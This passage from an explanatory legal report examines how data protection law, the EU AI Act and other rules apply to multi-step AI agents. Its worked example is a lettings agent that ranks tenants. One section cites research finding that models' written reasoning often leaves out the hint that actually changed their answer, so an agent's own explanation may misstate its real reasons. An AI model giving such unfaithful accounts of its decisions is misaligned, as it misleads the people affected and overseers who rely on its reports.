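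The Public Law Project, a legal charity, warned Parliament that the bill could miss an opportunity to clarify the safeguards. Article 22C requires "human intervention" but does not say how thorough the review must be. The same Act is more specific about the police, who must reconsider a decision with "meaningful human involvement" if they withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation. Ministers can add similar detail to Article 22C by regulation. Until they do, organisations have the ICO's draft, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

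### What a reviewer must be able to do

The ICO's criteria for reviewing a complaint are similar to its criteria for involvement before a decision, including those on authority, training and record-keeping. Spot checks do not count here either, because the affected person must be able to start the review.

The ICO asks more of this reviewer in one respect. The reviewer should have the original facts as well as the system's data, and must consider any new evidence the person sends, such as proof of Ana's date of birth.

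When an agent has made the decision, the reviewer also needs to know which conclusion to reopen. If they only check that Ben's 80 points fall short of the 90 he needed, they will confirm the ranking every time. They have to go back to the payslips and the bank statement and check whether the conclusion "income irregular" was right.

The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often these reviews change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. If reviewers change 5 of 25 contested rankings, the agency cannot conclude that 20% of all rankings are wrong, because people who can see a mistake are more likely to complain. A week without complaints might only mean that the people affected did not know they had grounds to complain.

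### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The leading judgment on what a company must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) delivered on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

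An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had explained too little. The agency told CK nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court. The court's expert thought that, to check the agency's answer, CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule.

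The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it had used and how. The Court based this on the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. If the assessment sent to the phone operator differed from the one CK received, the agency had to explain the difference.

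The expert's formula would not have met this standard. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company must still explain a complicated process, and the Court suggested that it might do so by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access that would expose a trade secret.

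An Austrian court applied the judgment three months later, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. A credit agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that the relevant information was secret, but it never gave the court that information despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, more than six years after the person concerned had complained in December 2018.

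### Explaining forty steps

A description of every step is not an adequate explanation, so the lettings agency can't meet its duty by sending Ben a log of all forty steps. It has to explain briefly what determined the outcome. This is easy in Ana's case, where the agency can say that the AI agent matched her to a court record and that she would have had a viewing without the match.

Ben's case is harder because no single finding lost him the viewing. An accurate list of single changes would make it look as if none of the findings mattered. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court's judgment against SCHUFA, offers a partial solution. The court ordered SCHUFA to state what each score would have been without each item of data. Where several similar items made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to group them and give the score without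 the whole group.

If twelve of Ben's findings are about slow replies, then without them he would have had 92 points and a viewing. This gives him something to contest, for instance by explaining that he works nights. The Bayreuth order does not quite cover his case, because each finding changes his score, even though none alone changes the outcome. The same method would still work.

But the result depends on how the agency groups the findings. If it sorted the twenty findings into four groups of five, removing any one group would give Ben 85 points, and again nothing would appear to have mattered. A helpful agency would look for the smallest set of related findings that changes the outcome.

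### What the record must hold

The person who reviews Ben's complaint needs far more information than the explanation given to Ben. The ICO says a system should produce an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each one. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why it did not choose them. In its work on agents, the ICO warns that opaque tool calls and unplanned actions can make it hard to tell what data an agent is using and where it is making decisions.

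For the lettings agent, an adequate record would include the following:

| Record | In Ben's case | What it lets the reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | His payslips, bank statement and emails as they stood that day | Whether the agent misread a document |
| Tool results | Each search and what it returned, including searches that found nothing | Whether the agent missed evidence or had none |
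| Versions | The model, instructions, scoring rules and settings in use | Whether an update has changed the agent since |
| Intermediate conclusions | "Income irregular", with the time and the documents behind it | Where a mistake began and which later steps used it |
| Alternatives dropped | A plan to ask his employer about the irregular month | Whether the agent passed over a fairer option |
| Approvals | Who approved the list, what was on the screen and for how long | Whether anyone considered Ben |

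The record also has to cover the queue, because Ben's place depended on everyone else's points and on how many slots were left. The reviewer can look at this part of the record, but the agency could not simply send Ben the other applicants' details.

The options an agent rejected are the hardest item to record. A conventional program that compares five options can save all five scores, but a language model may output only the option it chose. The developer can instruct it to list the others, but that list is text the model generates rather than a direct record of the comparison, and it may be incomplete.

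Keeping all this creates its own privacy problem. After eight working weeks, the agency would hold payslips and inferences about 20,000 applicants. The AEPD lists excessive retention among the threats agents pose, and strict retention periods among the remedies. But if the agency deletes its logs after 30 days and Ben complains after 60, the reviewer will have nothing to examine. The agency could reasonably compromise by keeping records of the steps that evaluated an applicant for as long as a complaint is likely, and deleting the rest sooner.

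### Why a rerun may give another result

A reviewer without a good record might run the agent on Ben's file again to see whether he gets a viewing this time. By then the other applicants will have changed, the court database may have new entries, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

The result can differ even if all of these stay the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the randomness setting at zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the server's calculations varied slightly with the number of requests it was processing together. After the researchers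 rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone who controls the server can therefore repeat a result exactly, but a lettings agency that rents its model from a supplier probably doesn't control the server.

A small variation matters more in a chain because later steps build on it. Like an error, it also has many chances to occur over forty steps.

Reruns can still be useful if the reviewer does many of them and supplies the saved tool results instead of having the agent search again. Suppose Ben gets a viewing in 3 of 50 runs with the note about irregular income, and in 35 of 50 without it. That is strong evidence that the note makes the agent treat him worse. It does not prove what happened when the agent made the original decision, which only the original record can show.

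### The agent's own account of its reasons

It would be easier to ask the agent why it ranked Ben so low. The agent would give a fluent answer, but it would generate that answer after the ranking, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the ranking.

In a similar test, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But if the lettings agent had the same fault, it could attribute Ben's position to a missing reference when the actual cause was a month of sick pay.

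This problem is legal as well as technical, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet gave CK an explanation that did not match the result. An agency that forwards its agent's account without checking it could easily make the same mistake.

Notes the agent made while working are better evidence than an explanation written after a complaint. If later steps read the note "income irregular", it could have influenced them, and the reviewer can test its influence by rerunning those steps.

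### A complaint without a refusal

Suppose Ben applies for a flat in Leeds on a Monday. By Friday the viewings are over and nobody has written to him, so he assumes the flat was popular.

Article 22C requires the agency to tell him about the decision even if he never asks. This is the most useful duty for someone in his position, but it works only if the agency realises it has made an automated decision. An agency that believes its employee chose the list won't tell him, much like the employers in the ICO's recruitment study.

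When Ben uploaded his payslips, the agency also had a duty to tell him in its privacy notice that it makes automated decisions of this kind. A parallel duty covers data it collects elsewhere, such as court records. Regulators enforce the first duty, which is in Article 13. The European Data Protection Board lists that article among the legal grounds of the Uber fine. But Ben would learn from the notice only that software ranks applicants, not that it had ranked him too low for a viewing.

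If Ben becomes suspicious, he can ask for a copy of his data, even without a refusal. Most people discover an automated decision through this right of access, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The CJEU treats company-generated profiles as personal data, so the copy should include Ben's points and the note about his income. British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

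A similar disclosure helped the claimant in the LG Bayreuth case. The court went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her, and she described each loan she had sought and the rejection that followed. The court still required her to identify a concrete refusal before it would presume that the score had caused it. Ben's nearest equivalent would be a log showing when the last viewing slot was taken and how far down the list he was.

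The agency may reply that it owes him no explanation of its logic because an employee made the decision. He is still entitled to a copy of his data and can have an inaccurate note corrected, since neither right depends on Article 22. If the agency relies on legitimate interests, he can also object to its use of his data. He could use these rights to get "income irregular" removed from his file without having to argue about what counts as automated.

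The Dublin ranking might be unlawful from the start because none of the three exceptions applies, but the agency would still have to explain it. The privacy group noyb (2025) represented an Austrian man after an energy company automatically refused him because of a credit rating, without informing him. The Austrian authority found the rating unlawful and still ordered both the energy company and the credit agency to explain their decisions. It also barred the credit agency from running further automated checks on him without his consent. The decision was not final, and noyb expected an appeal.

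If the agency in Leeds ignores him, Ben can complain to the ICO. Its director of technology regulation has said publicly that AI agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*), but individual complaints may get less attention. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics were threatening the ICO with legal action and accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints.

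Going to court is expensive. The Bayreuth claimant won an explanation and €3,000 in damages, partly for the feeling of powerlessness that unexplained automated processing can cause. But most of her other claims failed, and she had to pay three-quarters of the costs of the case.

### What can still be reversed

Even if Ben's complaint succeeds, the flat will probably be gone. Viewing slots can fill within five hours, but the agency has up to a month to respond. Once the flat is let, the agency could not give it to him without evicting a tenant who has done nothing wrong.

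The agency can still correct whatever affects his next application. It can delete the note, restore his priority, remove Ana's court match and reopen Cleo's file. It could also offer Ben the first viewing of the next similar flat, although someone else would then lose a place. If the agent has passed its conclusion to a landlord, the agency can send a correction, but the landlord may already have chosen another tenant.

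Money is a poor substitute for a home, and the right amount is hard to calculate. A viewing would not have guaranteed Ben the tenancy, so he would have to show what his lost chance was worth. If twelve people viewed the flat and each was equally likely to get it, he lost a one-in-twelve chance.

The ICO says that how an organisation lets people make representations should depend partly on how far it can reverse or mitigate a decision's effects in time. This is a good reason to hear from lettings applicants before the invitations go out. At nine o'clock, the agency could send each of the 440 people outside the top 60 a short list of the main findings about them, and hold back the viewings until the afternoon. If one in ten replied, an employee would need about 3 hours 40 minutes to review the replies at five minutes each. Ben could then send his bank statement while he could still get a viewing.

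## Oversight duties that do not depend on the word "solely"

If a careful employee had examined every file, Ben would lose his right to an explanation and a human review, even though the agent would still have written the twenty findings the employee read. Several other laws apply even when a person makes the final decision. Most of them don't cover a private lettings agency, but some deal with long chains of automated steps better than Article 22 does.

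### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. In the lettings example, the software company that sells the agent is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

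- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

The oversight must also match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. An agent that takes forty steps on its own therefore needs more oversight than a program that calculates one score. The overseer's powers cover the system's whole operation, so nobody first has to establish which step was the decision.

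A safe halt is harder to define for an agent than for a machine. If an overseer stops the lettings agent after it has sent 35 of the day's 60 invitations, the 35 people invited keep their viewings, and the 48-hour deadlines keep running for everyone the agent has asked for a document. A safe state would presumably mean holding the other 25 slots and suspending the deadlines, which the software company would have to build in.

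Article 14 directly regulates one kind of intermediate step, a match made by remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Before a deployer acts on such a match, at least two competent people must each verify it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule did not cover Ana's case because the agent matched her to a court record by name, but a similar rule for court records would probably have saved her viewing.

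The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The agency would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the agent and suspend its use if there was reason to think the agent presented a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and tell applicants that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

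The last two duties would help Ben. He would learn about the software even if an employee had made the decision. A log would still exist if he complained after 60 days, though it might not show why the agent classified his income as irregular.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the software company can put a warning on the employee's screen, but only the agency can move the one o'clock deadline that makes the employee hurry. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not change how often professionals followed the model. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, where automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they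 made with AI assistance. He thinks Article 14 anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act has no category for agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk. One that answers customers' questions and processes refunds may run on the same language model and use similar tools, but it usually isn't high-risk. It becomes high-risk if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

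Annex III lists the high-risk uses relevant here, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It does not list private lettings. The closest entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and it is arguable whether the lettings agent does this.

Recital 58 of the Act supports treating the tenant-screening agent as a high-risk credit assessment system, because the recital gives access to housing as one reason why credit assessment is high-risk. The agent also reads payslips and court records largely to predict whether someone will pay. The agency could reply that a tenant who pays rent in advance receives no credit, and that the EU could have listed private housing if it had wanted to. But the recital makes it quite plausible that the agent is covered, at least if its provider markets it as a way to find tenants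 who pay reliably.

If the agent is high-risk, the oversight duties apply to the whole system, including steps unrelated to credit. This avoids much of the difficulty of dividing a chain into decisions. But classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. If an agency bought a general-purpose agent and instructed it to assess applicants' credit, the agency would take on the provider's duties, because it had changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one.

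Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list. It applies if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
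- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

An agent's developer might sell the chain as four separate tools for reading documents, searching court records, checking income and arranging the results, and call the first three preparatory. The Act limits this tactic because a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so a tool that infers "income irregular" from payslips is profiling Ben, however little that finding affects him. Under Article 22, by contrast, his case is so difficult because each finding has only a small effect.

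A tool that only checks for a payslip does not obviously profile anyone. Its provider could claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, even though closing Cleo's file clearly influences the outcome of her application.

Bauer reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, discusses the draft guidelines alongside this year's amendments to the Act.

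### The application dates

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This regulation was part of the same November 2025 package as the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR, but it moved through the institutions much faster. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

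Until then, Bauer expects contracts, if anything, to settle whether a provider's human oversight is real. That could help an agency that negotiates with its software supplier, but applicants are not parties to the contract.

### Overseeing the process or approving each decision

Baum and Laux think it is a mistake to treat Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act as two versions of the same demand for a human, as lawyers often do. They note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires a human on the loop. Baum and Laux call the first role constitutive and the second corrective.

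A corrective overseer can intervene in more places. Baum and Laux list the AI system, the employee who approves its output, that employee's tools, the organisation around the process, and the output before it takes effect. The lettings employee can change only the list, but an overseer of the whole process could stop the agent from matching court records by name, give the employee the dates of birth, or move the one o'clock deadline.

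Suppose a fault in the matching wrongly links five applicants a day to someone else's court record, or 100 over 20 working days. An employee who reviews every match and catches 60% of the mistakes will leave 40 people wrongly marked down. An overseer who discovers the fault after five days and has it fixed will leave 25 people wrongly marked down, without having looked at most of the files. If the overseer takes ten days, 50 people will be wrongly marked down.

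An overseer of the process therefore protects people better against faults that recur and come to light quickly. Agents probably have many such faults, because they apply the same model and the same stored conclusions to every file. But if the agent misreads one bank statement, no pattern will appear, and only someone who opens that file can notice the mistake. The overseer's correction also comes too late for the first 25 people. A sensible agency would want both kinds of review, but if it can have only one, an overseer with real power over the process is probably more useful than an employee with 30 seconds per file.

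Someone can have the power to stop a system and never be ready to use it, which is why Baum and Laux treat a corrective position as necessary but not sufficient for effective oversight. An overseer also needs to be able to see how the system's behaviour has changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They want providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the lettings agent, the affected people would include the 440 a day who get no viewing.

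Where someone draws the boundaries of the process still matters under Article 14, but it affects only the kind of oversight required, whereas under Article 22 it can determine whether any safeguards apply. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could react. The same driver has a different role in each of these processes. Similarly, the lettings employee is essential to the list, could perhaps correct a priority, and has no part in the reminder emails.

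### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 14 gives applicants no right they can claim themselves, but the European Commission's *Article 86* lets them require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

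A human decision based on an AI system's output is enough. This would help someone like the Uber driver who could not find out about the software because he had an interview before his deactivation. The interview would no longer defeat his request, because the software had a role even if people made the final decision.

Ben would still have to point to a decision with a significant effect, which is a problem because he never received a refusal. Article 86 also gives him no right to contest the outcome or have it reviewed, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the ranking was solely automated, he would use the GDPR instead. Article 86 is therefore most useful when an employee really chose the top 60 from a ranking the agent produced.

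It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. The postponement that White & Case describe concerns Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that people may already have the right. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so a deployer could object that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

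### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to companies that organise work through an app, such as Uber. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees. The rules cover systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting these people, so a platform can't avoid them by having a person approve each decision. The decisions covered include those about access to work, earnings, the price of individual jobs and the suspension of accounts.

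The directive addresses effects that build up over time. A platform must evaluate the impact of individual decisions that its automated systems took or supported at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

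An evaluation of this kind could reveal the loss of £1.78 a ride that Oxera estimated for UK drivers. A driver would not have to prove that any one fare was significantly too low, because the platform has the data on all fares and must examine their effects itself. However, a driver losing £5,337 a year could wait two years for an evaluation. Even if the platform found that fares were low, it would not have to raise them unless it had infringed someone's rights.

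The platform must employ enough people to carry out this oversight, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Unlike Article 22, the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so. Spain's data protection authority had warned that organisations may make life difficult for reviewers who disagree with automated decisions, and this protection directly addresses that risk.

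Under the directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or make another decision that harms them as much. The exceptions in Article 22, such as explicit consent, do not apply. A platform covered by the directive could not lawfully leave suspensions to software, as the Dutch authority found Uber had done. But the directive sets no standard for how carefully the human must consider the case, so someone who merely clicks "confirm" presents the same problem as before.

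Workers can also get an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

National governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into law. A directive does not by itself bind a private company, so a driver's position after that date depends on the law of the country where they work. If the government has not legislated, the driver can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but cannot enforce the directive directly against the platform. Existing national law may cover part of the subject. Spain, for instance, has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that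 affect working conditions. The directive does not apply in the UK.

The evaluation would transfer well to a lettings agency, though an agency is not a labour platform. A tenants' union would take the place of workers' representatives, and the evaluation could reveal the late booking forms.

### What an official must know about the system

British public authorities have a duty of inquiry that is much older than any law on AI. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) is about how this duty applies when an official relies on an AI system's recommendation.

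The duty comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. It therefore had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education minister considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

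The minister lost in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much an official needs to find out would depend on the statute and on how and how much the official relies on the system.

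Suppose a council uses the lettings agent to allocate its own flats, and a housing officer makes the final choice after reading each file. The officer sees a court record in Ana's file and puts her last. Under Article 22C, Ana probably can't claim the safeguards, because the officer read her file carefully. Under Huq's approach, a court could still examine whether the officer knew that the agent matches records by name alone. In Ben's case, it could examine whether the officer knew how the agent combined its findings.

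This duty deals with chains better than the "solely automated" test, because an official who relies on more of the agent's conclusions needs to know more about how it reaches them. But courts apply the duty cautiously. Huq explains that under the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* judgment, the authority decides what to investigate and how far. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it, so it is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. However, the Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that information matters more as an authority's discretion widens. Choosing "suitable tenants" involves a good deal of discretion.

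Huq discusses an objection by the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts the ordinary standard is sufficient and wants a more demanding duty when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the ordinary standard can already accommodate this concern, because a system's reliability may become central to whether a decision that depends on it is rational. He may be right in principle, but the threshold for a breach remains high. If a housing officer had read a competent test report showing that 2% of matches were wrong, that would probably count as adequate inquiry, even if Ana's match was among the 2%.

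*Bridges* (2020), a case about facial recognition and equality law, gives some support to Huq's approach. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty partly because they never took reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's claim to commercial secrecy did not excuse them. The equality duty is statutory and stricter, so the case supports Huq only by analogy.

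Complicated supply chains make proper inquiry harder. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source, relevance or quality of its key inputs. A council could easily be in that position if it buys an agent that buys court matches and income checks from other firms.

The remedy is also limited. The claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. A court that finds a breach will usually send the decision back to be retaken. And the duty binds public authorities, so it doesn't help anyone who applies to the private agency in Leeds.

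### UK regulators on agents

Private firms in Britain answer to sector regulators, some of which have begun to address agents directly. The ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), describes their work so far and how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November they sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), also explains what they expect of firms bringing these products to market.

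A personal agent acts for the customer who uses it, while the lettings agent acts for a business and judges other people. The two could interact if Ben used a personal agent to apply for flats and answer emails at three in the morning. Slow replies would no longer count against him in the ranking, although he would be just as reliable a tenant as before, and applicants who still write their own emails would rank lower.

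An earlier DRCF paper is closer to the lettings case. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the paper emphasises that human involvement in legally or otherwise significant decisions must be real and that agents need to produce auditable records, and it calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must defer to a person. One such threshold would be a limit on the total points an applicant can lose before someone reviews the file, though the law firm's summary gives no figures or method for setting one.

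The FCA published its expectations for financial firms on 23 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. They also remain subject to the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

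These duties apply whether or not a person approved each output. A bank whose agent gradually disadvantaged a group of borrowers could breach the Consumer Duty even if a person had signed off every decision. This makes the duties suited to harm that emerges across thousands of steps, but the FCA acts against firms and does not explain to each borrower what happened. It also has no general authority over lettings, so it would oversee the agency only for regulated business, such as selling insurance to landlords.

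### California's rules on replacing human decisions

California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on automated decision-making technology that avoid the word "solely" but set a similar test. They took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply mainly to larger companies. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those that provide or deny housing, work, education, healthcare or financial services.

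The regulations cover technology that processes personal information to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. The second phrase seems to extend to systems that do most of the work while a person does the rest. But the regulations define it as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
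- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This closely resembles the ICO's list but explicitly requires the reviewer to consider other relevant information, such as the date of birth in Ana's case.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. Under that wording, the rules would still have applied to the agency if a careful employee had relied mainly on the agent's ranking. The regulator removed the phrase in 2025 before adopting the final version, so businesses have much the same reason to add a reviewer as they do under Article 22.

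A company that the regulations cover must tell people about the technology before using it, explain how it worked in their case if they ask, and generally let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The advance notice would help Ben most, because he would know about the ranking before he lost a viewing. But he would still have to show that a missed viewing amounts to a denial of housing, so the final text does little to solve the problem of decisions made through chains of small automated steps.

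### The rules compared

The last column assumes that an agency in the relevant place uses the agent on its present scale.

| Rule | What triggers it | What is assessed | What people must do | In the lettings example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | The system and its operation | Monitor it, and be able to override and stop it | Trained overseers in Dublin from December 2027, if the agent evaluates creditworthiness |
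| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The decision and the system's part in it | Explain both on request | An explanation for Ben, if he can identify a decision and the agent is high-risk |
| Platform Work Directive | A system that takes or supports decisions about platform workers | Individual decisions and their effects over time | Evaluate effects every two years, review contested decisions and decide on suspensions | Nothing, though a similar evaluation would reveal the late booking forms |
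| *Tameside* duty | A public authority's decision | What the official knew | Make reasonable inquiries, on Huq's view also about the system | Nothing for a private agency; a council might need to know how the agent matches names |
| FCA expectations | A regulated firm's use of AI | The firm's control of the system and the outcomes for customers | Understand the system's autonomy and risks, and control them | Nothing, unless the agency also sells regulated products |
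| California's regulations | Technology that replaces human involvement in a significant decision | The decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the result | For a large agency in California that rubber-stamps the list, advance notice and an opt-out or human appeal |
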